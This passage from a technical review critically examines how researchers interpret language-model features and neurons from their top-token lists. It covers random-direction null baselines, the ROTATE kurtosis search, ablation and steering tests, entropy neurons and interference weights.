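To check their classification, Liu and Deng compared it with the answers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the judge described earlier. In each of eight layers per model, they sampled 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

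κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With equal numbers in the two groups, chance agreement is 0.5. For the decoder lists of Gemma-2-9B, the judge and the tests agreed on 90.8 per cent of features, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.82. The average kappa over all three models and both analyses was 0.83.

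This is high, but the sample excluded the features that are hardest to classify, those that passed only one or two tests. Under the same normal model, with correlations of 0.6, about 28 per cent of features in the calibration layer pass all three tests, 28 per cent fail all three, and 44 per cent pass one or two.

Liu and Deng's rule counts the features in between as not semantic. If the judge found half of those features' lists coherent, overall agreement in Gemma-2-9B would be about 73 per cent and kappa about 0.47. The figure of half is a guess, but the calculation shows how much the result could depend on the missing features.

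The judge's criteria also overlap with the tests'. Under the judge's instructions, a list of one word with different endings or capital letters counts as having a coherent meaning, and such a list also gets a high spelling similarity. As the section on random directions showed, a random direction can produce this kind of list from a single coincidence. Agreement between the judge and the tests is therefore evidence that the lists are coherent, but not that they are unlikely to arise by chance.

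The features that failed all three tests give a rough idea of how often the judge labels a meaningless list coherent. It labelled 14 per cent of their lists coherent in Gemma-2-9B, 9 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these features may be meaningful ones that the tests missed, so the judge's error rate on random lists could be higher or lower.

### Searching for high kurtosis

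Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to find new vectors, whereas the methods so far score existing ones. Their method, ROTATE, starts with the weight vector of a neuron in a feed-forward layer. This vector often mixes several concepts, so ROTATE tries to split it into directions with one concept each, which they call vocabulary channels.

Let *w* be the neuron's vector, *v* the channel and K(v) the excess kurtosis of the channel's token scores. ROTATE rotates *w* into a vector *v* that minimises

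1 − cos(v, w) − λ ln(1 + K(v))

The first part of ROTATE's objective keeps the channel close to the neuron, and the second rewards high kurtosis. The constant λ balances the two. After finding a channel, ROTATE hides its most extreme tokens so that the next search has to find different ones. It does this 50 times for each vector, without running any text through the model.

Some evidence for kurtosis comes from neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts. The median of these neurons had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

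These percentages are less decisive than they sound. If 1 per cent of Llama-2's neurons were known concept neurons and we kept every neuron above the 90th percentile, we would keep half of the concept neurons and about a tenth of the rest. Only about one in 20 of the neurons we kept would be a known concept neuron, though some of the others might encode concepts that nobody has identified. The known concept neurons also have tidy token lists to begin with, so the unusual shape of their scores isn't surprising.

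Avrahamy and colleagues also followed the kurtosis of neurons in OLMo-2-7B through training. It was near zero at the start, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the middle and final layers. They conclude that high kurtosis is a learned property.

The untrained model is a weak null baseline for this purpose because its unembedding matrix is random too. The matrix's token vectors have about equal lengths and no clusters, so nearly any direction has a kurtosis near zero. Some of the rise in kurtosis during training could come from changes in the matrix rather than in the neurons' output weights. Multiplying the neurons' original random vectors by the trained matrix would separate the two causes. The differences between layers are better evidence because all layers share one unembedding matrix.

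Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each score, so a single very long token vector can dominate it. This is why ROTATE kept finding the undertrained tokens mentioned earlier until Avrahamy and colleagues hid them.

### A search needs a null that searches too

ROTATE chooses each channel for its high kurtosis, so the right comparison is the best result that the same search can get from a meaningless starting vector, not a random direction.

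Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so a fixed token's cosine with a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or 1/48. Take any starting vector *w* of length 1, and any token whose vector is perpendicular to it. If *u* is the token's direction, also with length 1, we can construct

v = 0.9 w + 0.436 u

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with *w*, so it looks similar to the neuron. But its cosine with the token is 0.436, or 0.436 × 48 = 21 standard deviations, while the top token of a random direction in this vocabulary is usually about 4.6 standard deviations up. We could have chosen almost any token, and its close variants would also have risen.

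This move would raise ROTATE's score. One token at 21 standard deviations gives an excess kurtosis of about 21⁴/256,000 ≈ 0.75. With λ = 0.3, one of the values Avrahamy and colleagues tried, the reward is 0.3 × ln 1.75 = 0.17, while the penalty for leaving the starting vector is 0.1. The search could therefore produce tidy lists from pure noise.

Real channels probably move further from the neuron than this. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.9 with *w* must have a cosine of at least 0.62 with each other, but in the best settings that Avrahamy and colleagues found, the average absolute cosine between channels was only 0.22. If the channels share only the neuron, their typical cosine with it is √0.22, or 0.47. A channel at that cosine could lift a chosen token by about 42 standard deviations.

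Avrahamy and colleagues report that the 50 channels together rebuild the neuron's vector with a cosine above 0.95. This is less impressive than it seems, because the random parts of the vectors mostly cancel when added. Fifty vectors that each have a cosine of 0.47 with *w*, and are otherwise random, sum to a vector with a cosine of about 0.97 with *w*.

Avrahamy and colleagues also checked whether channels only reorder the neuron's own top tokens. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, they took each channel's top 50 tokens and looked up their ranks under the neuron's original vector. The median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, and 97.1 per cent of the tokens were outside the top 200. They take this as evidence that ROTATE finds tokens missing from the ordinary list of top tokens.

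But tokens chosen at random would have a median rank of about 128,000. We would also expect a result this close to chance if the tokens came from the search itself, as in the example above.

Two details count against that explanation. If the tokens were random, only 0.08 per cent of them would be in the neuron's top 200, but 2.9 per cent were, about 37 times as many. Some channels also have their readable tokens at the bottom of the list, so their top 50 tokens are probably noise, which would pull the median towards the middle even if the other channels were accurate. Separate results for the two kinds of channel would help to settle this.

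A search-matched null would be a more direct test. This would mean drawing random vectors with the mean and covariance of real neurons, then running ROTATE on them with the same λ, hidden tokens and number of rounds. If the resulting channels had equally high kurtosis and tidy lists, neither property would be evidence about the neuron. Avrahamy and colleagues don't report such a run. It would take little compute, because their sample of 100 neurons per layer took less than 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

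### Do the channels predict anything?

A channel found by a search can still be correct, and Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels in ways that don't depend on kurtosis. In their faithfulness test, a language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and from real text that matched it. Another prompt then produced 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the sentences that fit (p < 0.05).

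For the completeness test, a judge saw five descriptions and a text that activated the neuron. One described the channel that best matched the text, and the other four came from other neurons. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
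| Faithfulness, best autoencoder baseline | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Faithfulness, random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |

The random baseline for faithfulness is much higher than the 5 per cent one might expect from a significance test at p < 0.05. Sentences written to fit a description may activate a neuron more than unrelated sentences for reasons that have little to do with the channel. ROTATE still scored about two to three times the baseline.

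However, the baseline doesn't account for every channel being partly made of the neuron. If a channel has a cosine of 0.47 with the neuron, text that matches the channel will also tend to activate the neuron, whichever tokens the search added. A fairer control would move the neuron's vector the same distance towards a random token, then describe and test the result the same way.

Avrahamy and colleagues also tested descriptions based on the neuron's ordinary token list. They took the top 50 tokens as one channel, hid them, took the next 50, and so on. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, only 10 per cent of these channels passed the faithfulness test, and the completeness score was 4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that when a neuron mixes several concepts, its raw token list can mislead readers about what activates it. The result also shows that ROTATE's better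 scores don't come from the testing procedure alone.

ROTATE gave consistent results across repeat runs. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it four times on 50 neurons, with a different random start each time, and paired the most similar channels from different runs. The paired channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Their top tokens had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.8, which means that, on average, 80 per cent of the tokens that appeared in either list appeared in both.

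This rules out the random start as the source of the channels, but not the unembedding matrix, because the search may converge on the same tight cluster of token vectors every time. Repeat runs from a random vector might agree just as well. The completeness scores are more helpful, since the judge could often tell a neuron's channels from those of other neurons.

For each text that strongly activated a neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues also found the channel that best matched the text and subtracted it from the neuron's vector. This reduced the neuron's activation to near zero, whereas subtracting a different channel left it almost unchanged.

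Some difference is guaranteed, because they chose the channel that contributed most on that text. But its size is hard to explain if the channels are arbitrary. By the estimates above, removing an arbitrary vector with a cosine of 0.47 would typically reduce the activation by only about 22 per cent. Removing the best of 50 would reduce it more, though probably not to near zero.

One test of output weights fed a neuron's vector into the model in place of a word and had the model write out what the vector represented. Removing a channel first made that channel's top 50 tokens 87 to 90 per cent less common in the text the model wrote, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common.

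A drop in the frequency of a channel's tokens after removal is weak evidence on its own, because subtracting a vector that points at a token lowers that token's score. The frequency before removal is more informative. In one example, a channel's tokens made up about 18 per cent of the text before removal and 2 per cent after. Fifty tokens picked at random from Gemma's vocabulary would make up about 0.02 per cent if all tokens were equally common, so the neuron's vector must already have contained something related to the channel's tokens. Comparing the starting frequencies for all the channels with those for channels found from random vectors would show how typical this example is.

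## Does a list that beats the baseline tell us what the feature does?

A top-token list predicts that the tokens at the top should become more likely when the feature is active. This prediction can fail even when the list is far outside the null baseline, because the feature's effect may be too weak to matter or later layers may cancel it. A feature with a messy list can also be important. Researchers test what a feature does by removing it while the model processes text (ablation) or turning it up (steering), and observing how the output changes.

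### Removing a feature

Liu and Deng ran ablations on features that had passed their three tests for tidy lists, in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text that activated it most, cut the text off where the activation peaked, set the activation to zero, and measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed. For comparison, they removed another feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length but an untidy list, and measured the change in the same token's logit.

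| Layer | Median change, tidy list | Median change, matched feature | Pairs in which the tidy-list feature had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for features with tidy lists and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The tidy-list feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 0.8 in a token's logit multiplies or divides its odds by 2.2, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

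The comparison favours the first feature, though, because both effects are measured at a token chosen from that feature's list. Suppose both features were random directions, equally active, at the very end of the model. In Gemma's vocabulary, the first feature's top token would score about 4.6 standard deviations above average. That token is arbitrary for the second feature, so its score under that feature would typically be only 0.67 standard deviations from zero. The first feature's effect on the token would be about seven times as large, and it would win almost every pair. A win rate near 100 per cent is therefore no evidence that the first feature means anything.

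The size of the gap is better evidence. The ratio between the two medians ranges from 11 to about 230 across the layers, and is typically about 35. But an ablation subtracts the decoder vector multiplied by the activation, and Liu and Deng describe matching only the vector's length. They measured the first feature where its activation peaked, while the other just happened to be active there. If the first was five times as active as the other, two random directions would give a ratio of 7 × 5 = 35.

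Liu and Deng also measured the change in the whole output distribution, a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of token. The median KL divergence was between 0.016 and 0.38 for the tidy-list features and between 0.0001 and 0.005 for the others. This is a fairer comparison, but activation strength could still explain the difference. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the tidy-list features would produce the observed ratios if they were 4 to 28 times as active as the others.

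A stricter control would read each feature at its own top token and match the pair on activation multiplied by length. It would also keep the sign of the change. Liu and Deng report absolute changes, so a token that became more likely after the ablation would count as a success, even though the list predicts that it should become less likely.

Near the end of the model, even this control will almost always confirm the list, because a random vector there would also raise its own top tokens. An ablation there can show that the effect is large on real text, but not that the list is better than chance. The test is stricter in earlier layers, because the effect has to persist through the rest of the model.

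That makes the result for layer 5 of Gemma look impressive, since more than 30 layers follow it. But Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early feature that recognises *ice* is likely to have *ice* at the top of its list. Liu and Deng cut the text off where the feature is most active, which would be at the word *ice*. The experiment would then measure the logit of a second *ice* straight after the first, a continuation to which the model would rarely assign much probability. Reporting the token's probability before and after would show whether the change matters.

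### Turning a feature up

Most features had low output scores in the tests by Arad and colleagues, so even strong steering did little to promote their listed tokens. Layer depth explains much of this. In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, so the lists mostly matched the tokens that activate the features. In the last third, input scores were low and output scores were high. In the layers between, both scores were low.

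Steering with an early feature can make the model write words that often follow the main words in the feature's list. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with a feature that lists spellings of *primary*, the model wrote *school* over and over, as if the previous word had been *primary*. A feature that lists forms of *have* produced *been*, and one that lists forms of *contact* produced *lenses*. *Been* and *lenses* do appear in their features' lists, but below the top. A reader who predicted the feature's effect from the main theme of its list would expect the wrong words.

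The AxBench results are a more independent test because their scores don't depend on the token lists. A judge rates whether the text contains a given concept, is fluent and follows the instructions, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average overall score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

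The paper describes the gain as two- to threefold, but that is relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues' own run without filtering had already beaten those scores. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. Filtering also discarded the concepts that belonged to the rejected features, so the filtered average covers a more favourable set of concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

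### When the effect depends on strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that steering at a single strength can make a label look right when it isn't. Their labels came from activating text, not from token lists. One feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on sentences like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added the feature's decoder vector at several strengths while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?"

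| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer, which shouldn't happen if the label described the feature's effect. At +500 the model instead wrote musings about thought and introspection. Only 12 of 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

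A feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example. Steering against it reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 6 to 100 per cent. The text stayed fluent. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent case. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to Qwen's text breaking down at the steering strengths that change its style, so the screen doesn't show that such cases are rare.

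A fixed list of promoted tokens can produce a fall at both ends, although the two seem to conflict. Enough steering in either direction makes tokens at one end of the list overtake those in the middle. In the toy model from the first section, the pet feature has a score of 3.0 for *cat*, 0.4 for *Paris* and −2.2 for *seven*. Suppose the context favours *Paris*, with a logit of 4 against 0 for the other four tokens. *Paris* then has a probability of 93 per cent. Adding the feature at strength 3 reduces this to 1.4 per cent, because *cat* and *dog* overtake *Paris*. Subtracting it at the same strength reduces the probability to 2.2 per cent, because *seven* overtakes *Paris*.

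Disclaimers may be in the middle of the Qwen feature's list. A strong enough random direction might also make them rarer whether it is added or subtracted, so the disclaimer rate for random directions is still needed for comparison.

When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with codes such as "Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 texts. It happened in 6 of 2,400 texts for 50 random directions that distorted the residual stream by a similar amount, and in none of 360 texts when they suppressed five other sets of three features. These results are good evidence that the damage is specific to those three features, but they don't test any label or token list.

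### Important features with unremarkable lists

A feature can also have a clear role in the model when its top-token list looks like noise, and one reason is that the feature is in an early layer. Llama-3.1-8B has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and the decoder vectors of its early features rarely give coherent lists. But when Liu and Deng multiplied the encoder vectors by the input embeddings, many features in those layers passed the tests. The pass rate was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. An early Llama feature may therefore respond to a clear set of tokens even if its top-token list is incoherent.

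In Gemma-2-9B, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors have an average cosine of about 0.8, and the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same, so both methods give similar results. In Gemma's early layers, we could mistake a tidy list that describes the feature's input for a description of its output.

One could try to translate an early feature's vector into the form that the last layer uses before calculating its token scores. Methods such as the tuned lens learn this kind of translation from a collection of texts, and the choice of texts affects the result. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one version of a related method to English texts and another to Chinese texts, then applied both to the same activations. In one model, Ministral-3-8B, the two versions gave different top tokens on 64 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two versions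 fitted to different texts in the same language differed on only 1 to 10 per cent. A translated token list could therefore partly reflect the texts used to learn the translation.

Other features affect what the model attends to. Each attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier ones, and a feature can change the query or the keys. Liu and Deng simulated this from the weights. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention went to ten features. By this definition, 54 per cent of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B are query specialists.

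In 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing a matched feature did. Liu and Deng chose the head to suit the specialist and didn't match activations, so the earlier reservations apply here too. In both Gemma models, features with untidy lists had somewhat stronger attention scores than those with tidy ones, though the groups overlapped a lot.

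Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, argues that there is a good reason for attention to avoid the directions that determine the next token. Attention averages information across positions, so if that information were already in the form of predictions, the predictions would blur together. In small 12-layer models, Oskin found that the token scores of what attention wrote were at an angle of 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final logits in every layer.

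Rotating the information that attention carries by 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When Oskin removed the averaging across positions, the two rotations did about equal damage. This supports the blurring explanation, at least in models of this size. A vector with an angle near 90 degrees still has token scores, but they don't match the final prediction, so a list made from them could easily mislead.

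A feature can also change the model's confidence through the final normalisation, even if it scores zero for every token. Suppose that two tokens score 30 and 20 before the model divides by 10, so that their logits are 3 and 2. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the first has a probability of 73 per cent. Now add a vector that doubles the length of the stream but is perpendicular to every unembedding vector, so that it scores zero for every token. The model now divides by 20, the logits become 1.5 and 1, and the first token's probability falls to 62 per cent.

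In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that work this way in the final layers of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have almost no direct effect on the logits, and these "entropy neurons" write almost entirely into those dimensions.

To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the prediction loss changed (the total effect). They repeated this with the divisor held fixed (the direct effect). For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it. Token scores and direct logit attribution do not capture the part of the effect that goes through the divisor.

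Some SAE features use the same dimensions. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) found that 0.4 per cent of features in layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B were partly aligned with the ten directions that affect the logits least. The top tokens of these features were typically undertrained. Removing one feature in this group changed the entropy of the output (how uncertain the model is) far more than removing a random feature did, and the change was smaller when they held the normalisation fixed. Other features in the group had little effect on entropy, so a list of undertrained tokens may come from a feature that controls confidence or from one that does something else.

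A better clue is the spread of the token scores relative to the length of the decoder vector. For an entropy neuron, this ratio is unusually small. Tests that look only for high scores or heavy tails would miss this, even though the ratio is far below the random-direction baseline.

A list can also show a feature's direct effect correctly but suggest the wrong purpose. Stolfo and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 410M that promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to ordinary word frequencies, though a reader of the list would expect the opposite. The researchers attribute this to the model's tendency to overpredict common tokens, which the neuron corrects.

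### Accidental entries in a real feature's list

Even when a list's main theme is right, some of its tokens may be there by accident. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Suppose a model stores five features in two dimensions as vectors of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, and the outputs use the same five vectors. Each feature should affect only its own output, to which it has a weight of 1. But it also has a weight of 0.31 to each of its two neighbours' outputs and −0.81 to each of the other two.

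Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. Under one of their definitions, a weight is real if removing it makes predictions worse, as measured by the loss, and interference otherwise. In their simplest models, real weights were mostly larger than interference weights. In a more complicated model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The paper describes these results as very preliminary.

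*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives examples of misleading large weights in a one-layer model trained on real text. For the token *IN*, the largest direct weight promotes *utions*, which never follows *IN* in the training text. A feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are useless or harmful. But a feature for Chinese text has helpful weights at the top of its list, so large weights aren't always misleading.

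The model tolerates a weight to *utions* because other parts of the model keep that token's probability very low after *IN*. Turner and colleagues measure this with a score they call effectiveness, which estimates how much a weight changes the output distribution. For a weight that adds *a* to the logit of a single token with probability *p*, the score is the average over the training text of

½ × a² × p(1 − p)

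If the weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 10 per cent, the token's probability rises by 0.18, to first order. If the token's probability is one in a million, the rise is 0.000002.

Sorting the weights of *IN* by effectiveness moved *utions* far down the list and moved plausible endings in capital letters up. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights increased the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. This approach requires running the model on a lot of text, so it loses the main convenience of token lists.

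Comparing a list with the random-direction baseline takes less work and can show which entries to doubt. A top-ten list has ten tokens even if the feature promotes only three. In Gemma-2's vocabulary, the other seven would be tokens that score roughly 4 to 4.6 standard deviations above average by chance. If the top three score 20 and the rest score about 4, the list is only weak evidence that the feature promotes the rest. It still could, because real weights can be as small as accidental ones.

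### Would a larger unit than the token help?

He and colleagues suggest reading scores in units that several tokens can share. They train a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding matrix itself, so that each token's vector becomes a sum of a few "readout features" g₁, g₂ and so on, plus the average vector μ and a remainder rₜ:

uₜ = μ + zₜ₁·g₁ + zₜ₂·g₂ + … + rₜ

They use this to explain the scores of whole activations, but the same algebra works for a decoder vector *d*:

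uₜ · d = μ · d + zₜ₁(g₁ · d) + zₜ₂(g₂ · d) + … + rₜ · d

Like the clustering described earlier, this could merge several spellings of a word into one item and also separate the meanings of an ambiguous token. In Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues chose eight readout features for each meaning of 20 ambiguous words from a benchmark, then used the features' contributions to identify the right meaning in new sentences. Accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when they shuffled the meanings in the training examples.

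The groups of tokens are also fairly stable. A newly trained dictionary recovered 72 to 75 per cent of the tokens that two other dictionaries agreed on, whereas looking up the nearest token vectors recovered 43 to 49 per cent. Individual readout features are less stable, because one training run may split what another keeps together. The part of the unembedding matrix that a dictionary doesn't reconstruct can also matter. When He and colleagues replaced one Gemma-4 model's unembedding matrix with its reconstruction, the top prediction stayed the same in only 33 per cent of cases.

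Readout features would make repetitive lists easier to read, but they still describe only the direct effect on the output. He and colleagues label each readout feature with tokens that use it strongly, so a reader still has to find a theme in a list of tokens. A random decoder vector would also have a top readout feature. With the 65,536 readout features used for Qwen3.5-2B, that feature would score about 4.3 standard deviations above average if the readout features' vectors are equally long, which is nearly as high as the top token score in an ordinary list.
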